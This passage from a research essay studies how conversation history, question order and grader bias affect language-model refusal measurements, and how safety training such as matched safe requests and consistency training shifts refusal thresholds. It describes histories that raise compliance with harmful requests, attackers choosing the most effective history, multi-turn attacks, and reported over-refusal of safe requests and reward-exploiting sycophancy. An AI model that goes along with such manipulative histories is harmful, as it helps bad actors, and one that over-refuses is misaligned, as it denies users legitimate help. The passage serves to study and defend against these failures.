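Accuracy also depends on what counts as a refusal. When the study counted only full refusals, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 points for the Claude and GPT models and by 0.3 points for Llama, which rarely gave partial refusals. The study collected both predictions and replies without any earlier conversation, so the results don't show whether a model can predict how conversation history will affect it.

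Jordan found another sign that models predict their own refusals imperfectly. When Claude Opus 5 wrote questions that it expected to find hard to answer, only 22.5% were usable, meaning that Opus 5 refused them at least once in four attempts. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions from examples that Opus 5 had actually refused or answered, 70.0% were usable. Asking a model whether it would answer a request can help researchers find promising test items, but it can't replace sending the request.

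### Questioning the grader in both directions

When a refusal test grades a model's actual replies, balanced keying can still correct for the grader's bias toward "yes". Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests, and a judge model outputs "yes" 5 percentage points too often on either of two questions. If the question is whether the reply withheld what the user wanted, the judge outputs "yes" for 35% of replies. If the question is whether the reply supplied it, the judge outputs "yes" for 75%, which implies a refusal rate of 25%. Averaging the two estimates, 35% and 25%, gives the correct rate of 30%.

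The two questions have to be exact opposites. "Did the reply refuse?" and "Did the reply comply?" are not, because the right answer to both may be "no" when the model gives partial help or asks for more detail.

A constant grading bias would not change the measured effect of history, because it would add the same amount to both rates, but grading may not be equally accurate after every history. In Jordan's benchmark experiment, the two judges disagreed on 18.3% of direct conversations and 11.1% of those with earlier turns. Jordan had the judges choose between four labels, which avoids a simple preference for "yes" or "no" but not other errors. One author also labelled 100 replies without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judges had agreed with each other on 89 of these replies, and the author disagreed with them on 8 of the 89. In 7 of those 8, the judges had counted the reply as declining,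 but the author thought it complied.

Graders can also refuse. When Röttger and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a grader, it declined to classify 11 of Mistral's replies, which contained instructions for serious crimes. The researchers counted all 11 as full compliance. Dropping them would have removed some of the worst replies and made Mistral look safer.

### What each order estimates

Order effects need a different remedy, because reversing an item's wording doesn't change which questions came before it. Survey researchers usually randomize or counterbalance the order of the questions. Researchers testing language models can also start a new conversation for every item.

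| Design | What comes before each request | What the compliance rate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversations | Nothing | Compliance with a first request |
| Random order | Other test items, in a new random order for each run | Average compliance over the histories that the test happens to create |
| Counterbalanced order | Other test items, in a planned set of orders | The average over the planned orders, and the effect of position |

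Random orders are balanced only in the long run. In a test of 60 items run ten times, one item's average position could easily be 20 and another's 41. Counterbalancing prevents this. With four requests, the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each request in each position once. However, B comes immediately after A in three of these orders and never immediately after C or D, so an effect of A on B would look like a property of B. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB avoid that problem because they keep the positions balanced and also put each request immediately after every other request once.

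Neither design reproduces ordinary use. If most of the test items are harmful requests, the randomized conversation before each item will consist mostly of harmful requests and refusals. The average could then be a precise estimate for conversations that hardly any users have.

### Averaging doesn't remove the effect

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time when asked directly, 30% after one conversation history and 2% after another. If a randomized test uses the three conditions equally often, the average compliance rate will be 14%. This is close to the direct rate, even though one history tripled compliance and the other cut it by four fifths. The 14% is an average of the three rates, not the model's true rate with the order effect removed, because the model doesn't comply 14% of the time in any condition.

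In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 language models 25 questions from a US census survey. They found that the models' answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, with a bias towards the option labelled A. When they averaged over different orders, the answers were close to evenly spread across the options, especially for models with no training beyond pretraining.

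If the order of two answers is randomized, a model that always picks option A will choose each answer half of the time, and so will a model that has no preference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that when answers were averaged across orders, models seemed to represent whichever social groups had the most evenly spread answers. In a refusal test, a model that always complies after one history and never after another would average 50% compliance, the same as a model that complies at random half of the time after either.

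In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash answer a 36-item questionnaire as fictional Korean adults and compared the results with a national survey of media use. To test the effect of question order, they had 1,141 of these personas answer three times in the original order and once in a random order that was drawn separately for each persona. The table gives the results of the first original-order run.

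| Share who use | Original order | Random order | National survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-form video | 33.4% | 60.1% | 69.8% |
| Social networks | 49.5% | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Paid content subscriptions | 40.1% | 49.8% | 22.9% |
| Generative AI | 41.1% | 46.9% | 13.8% |

Order changed five of the eight measures significantly. The three runs in the original order never differed by more than 2.8 points on any measure, and four of the five changes were larger than that. The fifth, a rise in metaverse use from 1.6% to 3.3%, was smaller.

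Randomizing brought the first two measures in the table closer to the survey and moved the other two further away. The average error across all eight fell only from 16.8 to 14.8 points. The models also misrepresented Korean media habits for other reasons, which a random order couldn't fix. Randomizing also couldn't show which earlier questions had lowered the figure for short-form video. Kim and Cho suggest that asking about it right after streaming and YouTube may have contributed. A planned set of orders could test this.

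Kim and Cho's questionnaire also shows why randomization can't replace balanced keying. A second model, EXAONE, seemed to agree too readily, but the questionnaire had no reverse-keyed items, so they could say only that the pattern was consistent with acquiescence.

### The mean and the worst case

An opinion poll needs the mean across question orders because it estimates a total for a population. If one order raises support for a policy by 5 points and another lowers it by 5, averaging the two gives a sensible result. Harm from a language model doesn't average out, because an extra refusal in one conversation doesn't undo the damage from a harmful reply in another.

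Users can also choose the history. In the example with rates of 10%, 30% and 2%, someone who knew which history worked best would get compliance 30% of the time, whatever the average. Over three independent attempts, they would have a 66% chance of at least one success, compared with 27% for someone who asked directly. A safety test therefore needs to report the highest rate as well as the mean.

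The mean is still the better figure for some purposes, such as estimating how often ordinary users meet an unnecessary refusal, preferably with each history weighted by how common it is in real use. For safe requests, the worst case is the history with the lowest compliance rate, and a developer who considered only the highest compliance rate for harmful requests might make the model refuse too much.

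Worst cases are harder to estimate than means. Suppose a researcher tests 20 histories, each in 50 conversations, and none of them changes the true compliance rate of 10%. By chance, the highest of the 20 observed rates will be about 18% on average. The researcher can avoid this bias by identifying the worst history in one set of conversations and measuring its compliance rate in another. Even then, a history that the researcher didn't test could be worse.

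The same problem affects the choice of requests. In Jordan's benchmark experiment, direct compliance was 42.3% in the trials used to select the requests and 23.1% in new trials. If the selection trials had served as the baseline, compliance could have appeared to fall by up to 19 points even if no history had any effect. Jordan avoided this by measuring direct compliance again.

### The direct request as the baseline

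A history effect also depends on what the researcher compares it with. It might seem fairer to compare a refused earlier request with an answered harmless question than with no history at all, because the two conversations are equally long. But the harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models in Jordan's main experiment, so using it as the baseline makes any other history look as if it raises compliance. In general,

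change from the harmless question = change from direct − effect of the harmless question

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the refused larger request changed compliance by −16.0 points, and the harmless question changed it by −29.5 points. Subtracting the second change from the first gives +13.5 points, an apparent increase. The table shows the five models for which Jordan's conclusion about the refused request would have changed.

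| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After a refused larger request | Change from direct | Change from the harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 | +13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 | +8.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 | +39.7 |

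With the harmless question as the baseline, the door-in-the-face technique would have seemed to work on all nine models. The first four would have shown a rise in compliance after the refused request instead of a fall, and GPT-5 mini would have shown a very large rise instead of a small change that was not significant. The other four complied more often after the refused request on either comparison.

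The harmless question is still a useful control. Comparing it with a direct request shows whether an answered question changes compliance, and comparing it with other histories of the same length shows which features of a history matter. On its own, it can't show whether a model has become more compliant than it would be with no history.

### A compact test design

The table sets out a test for whether harmless requests make a model more likely to comply with a harmful one.

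| Part of the test | Design |
|---|---|
| Target requests | About 200 clearly harmful requests and 200 safe partners with the same sensitive words, all newly written |
| Main conditions | Direct request; one answered harmless question on an unrelated topic; five such questions |
| Controls | A harmless question on the same topic; text of equal length with no request; the harmless questions with scripted refusals |
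| Conversations | A fresh conversation for every trial, with the target word for word the same |
| Histories | Several versions of each, rotated so that every target follows each version equally often |
| Repeats | Three per target and condition, run in random order over the same days |
| Grading | Two judges from other developers, who see only the target and the reply, plus a human check |
| Provider blocks | A separate count for each condition |

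The rotation prevents one unusual question from determining the result. Jordan rotated unrelated refusals by placing five different refused requests before each target. Mixing the conditions over the same days guards against unannounced changes to the model, which matters because only one of the nine models in that experiment had a fixed version. Kim and Cho took a similar precaution by rerunning the original order on the same day as the random one.

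Three repeats per request are enough. Jordan found that with 60 requests, going from one repeat to ten narrowed the margin of error for the effect of a refused larger request on Opus 5 only from 12.9 to 8.6 points. The variances behind these margins can also be used to compare three ways of allocating 600 conversations per condition.

| Requests | Repeats of each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
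| 60 | 10 | ±8.6 points |
| 200 | 3 | ±5.4 points |
| 600 | 1 | ±4.1 points |

A single repeat gives the most precise average, but three repeats give some information about which requests a history affects. Further repeats may add less than they seem to, since 23.3% of pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies to the same request under the same condition were identical.

Researchers should also treat the request as the unit of analysis and calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the requests. This gives the 36.5-point rise on Opus 5 a margin of 8.4 points, whereas treating Jordan's 600 conversations per condition as independent would have given about 5.3.

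Researchers should count provider blocks separately because an outside filter can change the result even when the model's behaviour stays the same. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the blocks disappeared after the staged dialogue, which also changed the final message. Jordan had assumed that earlier turns can't affect such blocks. Researchers can report one compliance rate that counts blocked requests as not fulfilled, to show what users experience, and another that excludes them, to describe the model.

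For each history, the results would include the mean effect on harmful and on safe requests, the changes in d' and c, and the number of requests that moved in each direction. The highest compliance rate should be measured in a second set of conversations, run after the first set has identified the worst history.

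## Whether the corrections carry over to safety training

Balanced keying and order randomization correct a survey's results without changing the respondents. Someone who agrees too readily still does so, but a balanced questionnaire cancels the effect out of the score. In safety training, the remedy has to change the model itself, because every reply goes straight to a user and there is no score to correct.

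Balance therefore works differently in training data, where nothing cancels out. If "kill" appears as often in requests the model should answer as in requests it should refuse, the word no longer predicts the right reply, and developers hope the model will learn to rely on something better. The argument for carrying the remedies over needs four premises:

- Some wording or conversation history changes the model's reply when it shouldn't.
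- Developers can arrange the training data so that this wording or history doesn't predict the right reply.
- A model trained on that data stops relying on it and judges the harm instead.
- The resulting balance between harmful replies and needless refusals is the one the developer wants.

The first premise holds for many words and some conversation histories, but other histories should change the reply, as with the question about Unix. Experiments have begun to test the rest.

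### Safe versions of harmful requests

Training a model only to refuse can make it refuse most safe questions that look sensitive. In *Safety for Whom?*, training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests reduced its unsafe replies on broader tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised its refusals of XSTest's safe questions from 2% to 74%.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains why refusals spread. When a training step teaches the model to refuse request x, the chance that it refuses another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to the similarity of the two:

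ΔP(refuse x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K is high when the model's outputs for two requests depend on its weights in similar ways, so that adjusting the weights for one request also changes the output for the other. K was high between harmful requests and safe ones that resembled them and stayed high throughout ordinary training, so the model came to refuse both more often.

The closest counterpart to balanced keying is to add safe versions of the harmful training requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each request and keep the rest. A request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them "legally and securely". They trained a Llama 3 model that had lost its earlier safety training, combining the same refusals with either 248 of these matched requests or about 22,000 general examples.

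| Answered examples added to the refusals | Harmful requests refused | Harmful-looking safe requests refused | School maths problems refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14% | 17% | 0% |
| 22,000 general examples | 99% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 248 matched requests | 92% | 59% | 1% |

The first two columns imply a d' of about −0.7 with the general examples and 1.2 with the matched ones, while c rises from −2.5 to −0.8. Matching therefore made the model better at telling the two sets apart and less ready to refuse.

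How closely the requests matched also mattered. When Xue and colleagues used two looser rewrites of the safe requests, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21% to 55% and 60%, and compliance with harmful ones fell from 8% to about 4%. Discriminability was highest with the closest match, at about 2.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.5 for the looser rewrites.

The comparison with general examples probably exaggerates the benefit, because a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems is an unusually poor baseline. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, three models trained on a similar mixture answered between 34% and 94% of harmful-looking safe requests, depending on the model and benchmark. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning, general examples caused no refusals of maths problems, but matched requests still reduced refusals of safe requests on one benchmark from 67% to 18%. Refusals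 of harmful requests on the same benchmark fell from 100% to 95%. All these figures come from searching for refusal phrases, which can miss partial help.

The filing cabinet example also raises an objection to the second premise. Balancing removes only the cues that both versions share, and "legally" now appears only in the safe version, so a model could learn to answer any request described as legal.

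Adding safe requests that resemble harmful ones is less effective. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* compared ordinary safety training with two versions that also used XSTest's 250 safe questions. One version added the questions as answered examples. The other used them in an earlier stage, which pushed the model's internal states for safe and harmful requests apart before it learned to refuse. The table gives the share of OR-Bench's safe requests that each model answered and, in brackets, the share of its replies to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe.

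| Model | Ordinary training | Safe questions added | Separation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% (72%) | 69% (77%) | 83% (81%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% (95%) | 53% (95%) | 71% (94%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% (93%) | 59% (91%) | 85% (91%) |

Adding the questions clearly helped only one model, while separating the internal states first helped all three with little loss of safety. Separating the states did reduce general knowledge somewhat. For example, Llama 3's score on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

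Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, report better results with safe requests alone, though their scoring makes the figures hard to compare. They wrote about 15,000 safe training prompts that look harmful, with replies that explain which reading of the prompt is safe and help with that one. Adding 1,300 of these to 12,000 general examples raised Llama 3 8B's rate of acceptable replies from 45% to 65% on difficult safe requests from OR-Bench, and from 95% to 96% on harmful ones. When the general examples came from a reasoning dataset, the rate rose from 98% to 100% on the safe requests and from 33% to 98% on the harmful ones.

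However, Zhang and colleagues count cautious partial help as acceptable for both kinds of request, so a model that always gave such help would score 100% on both without distinguishing between them. These results are good evidence that the replies became safer and more useful, but weak evidence that discriminability improved.

A model can learn to over-refuse from the form of the refusals in its training examples, as well as from which requests are refused. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found fewer false refusals when the training replies to harmful requests gave only the reasons for declining than when they contained a statement of refusal. This held with 256 to 2,048 safety examples.

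### The same request after different histories

The counterpart of order randomization is consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same reply to related prompts. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) sets out the basic method. The starting model answers a reference prompt x₀, and training then makes that answer y more likely after every other prompt in the set, by minimising

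L = −Σ log π(y | x), summed over every x except x₀

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. For history effects, x₀ would be the direct request, and the other prompts would be the same request after different histories. Order randomization averages over differences between replies, whereas consistency training is meant to remove them.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method on prompts with added text that had made models comply. For each model, they kept only the 830 to 1,330 cases in which it refused the plain request but fulfilled the altered one. They also tried matching the model's internal states for the two prompts instead of its replies. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on altered harmful requests and on safe requests written in a similar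 style.

| Training | Harmful requests not fulfilled | Safe requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 1.9% | 2.05 | 0.96 |
| Matching replies | 91.6% | 26.9% | 1.99 | −0.39 |
| Matching internal states | 76.0% | 4.8% | 2.33 | 0.46 |

On these two test sets, matching replies lowered the criterion by about 1.3 and left discriminability almost unchanged, although the margin of error for the change in d' is about 0.6 because there were only 105 safe requests. On a second set of harmful requests, the model fulfilled 67.8% before training and 2.9% afterwards, which would imply that d' rose by about 1.0. The training may have improved discrimination for some requests, but it also made the model much more inclined to refuse.

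The choice of training examples helps to explain the shift. Every training reply was one of the model's own refusals, so the data contained no safe requests that the model should still answer after the same additions. Irpan and colleagues expected that mixing in answered safe requests would fix the over-refusal, but they didn't test it. A training set that combined both remedies would put each harmful request and its safe counterpart after the same histories.

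Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) later extended consistency training to longer contexts in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They trained Gemma 3 27B on prompts in which a series of individually harmless statements pulled it towards one harmful persona. Training it to match replies kept it from adopting that persona and 43 others. In 20-turn conversations in which a user kept rejecting the model's answers, the same method almost eliminated replies that resembled distress. Three methods that matched internal states instead made such replies more common and weakened refusals of harmful requests. Both experiments show that training can reduce the effect of a long history, but neither used an ordinary series of answered requests.

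The model may also learn the training examples without learning the general rule, which would undermine the third premise. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, found that training on a fixed set of replies generalised poorly. In their alternative, the model writes new replies to the altered prompt at every step, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain prompt scores each token by how likely it would have been to write it. This kept the model from fulfilling about 99% of held-out harmful requests, even against an attacker trained specifically on that model. The abstract gives 87% as the fixed-reply method's success rate, but the introduction gives 87% as its failure rate, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

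Stronger multi-turn training can also make a model worse at telling harmful requests from safe ones. *TRACE* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist harmful requests spread over several turns. Before training, the model refused 5.5% of XSTest's safe questions. At the mildest training setting, it refused 12.2% of them, and attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time. At the strongest, it refused 47.5%, and attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. These figures imply that discrimination (d') fell from about 1.7 at the mildest setting to about 0.8 at the strongest.

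### Moving the threshold alone

Dong and colleagues deliberately shifted a model's criterion. On their test of when to use a tool, they recorded the model's internal states when it answered yes and when it answered no, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering direction. Adding this direction to the internal states as the model ran made it more likely to act. They then trained an unsteered copy to reproduce the steered model's answer probabilities (distillation) and, for comparison, trained other copies on the correct answers.

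As before, a higher criterion means more willingness to act, and discriminability is the steepness of the fitted curve.

| Model | Criterion at the start | Criterion after distillation | Criterion after correct answers | Discriminability at the start | Discriminability after distillation | Discriminability after correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.33 | +2.11 | +0.02 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
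| Qwen3.5-9B | −1.88 | −0.86 | −0.18 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −2.17 | −0.30 | +0.41 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −3.47 | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 |

Distillation moved the criterion on all four models, though on Gemma the change narrowly missed the study's significance threshold. Discriminability did not change significantly on any of them, but for Qwen3-8B and Mistral the data can't rule out a meaningful change. Distilling from a copy steered in a random direction moved the criterion at most a fifth as far. Training on correct answers moved the criterion and also raised discriminability. It raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, compared with 1 to 5 for distillation.

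The shift in the criterion carried over to six other benchmarks, where its effect on accuracy depended on the model's initial bias. Models that had been too reluctant to act improved by up to six points. Most of those that had been too ready to act lost up to four points, and one lost about ten. The improvement in discriminability (d') did not carry over. After training on correct answers, d' rose on some outside benchmarks and fell on others, and training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size.

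If refusals behave the same way, a remedy that only makes a model readier to refuse will reduce compliance with harmful requests but increase refusals of safe ones, and it can't remove a history effect. In the earlier worked example, a history that raised the criterion by 0.3 cut refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 84%. Training that lowers the criterion by 0.3 everywhere restores the 90% after that history. When users ask directly, though, the model now refuses 94% of harmful requests and 16% of safe ones, up from 10%. The criterion is still 0.3 higher after the history than for direct requests, and closing that gap requires a shift that depends on the history.

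### History that should count

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a prompt as an intent combined with a context, and sets the goal that a model behave equally well in every context that expresses the same intent. This goal is sensible when the intent is fixed, as in a request to impersonate a bank. In real conversations, however, the model has to infer the intent, partly from the context.

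*Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested 14 models on requests that look harmful but come from users with a harmless purpose. The models supplied 10.5% to 37.6% of the information the user needed when they saw only the request, and 25.1% to 72.1% when the user also stated the purpose. When the user instead explained the purpose over several turns, 13 of the 14 eventually supplied more than when the user stated it at the start. Training these models to ignore the user's purpose would undo that improvement. A stated purpose should therefore have some influence on the reply, but the right amount is hard to specify because a user with bad intentions can also claim a harmless purpose.

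Consistency training also depends on the reference reply being right. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, models complied with fewer high-risk security requests after a staged dialogue than when asked directly, so making the later replies match the direct ones would raise compliance. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by training only on requests the model had refused directly, but their method therefore can't correct a history that makes a model too cautious. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that, in models that researchers had deliberately given faults, consistency training suppressed some faults, such as exploiting flaws in a scoring system, but strengthened others, especially sycophancy.

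### Equal numbers and unequal harms

Equal numbers are right for a questionnaire whatever the size of the bias. In training, the proportions of harmful and safe examples help to set the model's threshold. Xue and colleagues' method gives each refusal example a weight of α and each answered example a weight of 1 − α. If the model fits the training data well and the two bell curves are equally wide, its criterion should be about

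c = ln[(1 − α) × safe examples ÷ (α × harmful examples)] ÷ d'

With equal numbers and equal weights, c is zero. At a d' of 2.56, the model then makes each kind of error 10% of the time, however serious the harm. The best threshold for actual use does depend on the harm. If 1% of requests are harmful, the best refusal rates are:

| Damage from one harmful reply, compared with one needless refusal | Best c | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused |
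|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | +0.90 | 65% | 1.5% |
| 99 times | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | −0.90 | 98.5% | 35% |

A balanced dataset is right only for the middle row. A developer could give more weight to refusals in the most dangerous categories and less in the mildest, but at this level of discriminability, a model at the strictest setting refuses a third of safe requests. If training on closely matched pairs raised d' to 4, a model using the best threshold for the most serious harms would refuse 99.5% of harmful requests and only 8% of safe ones.
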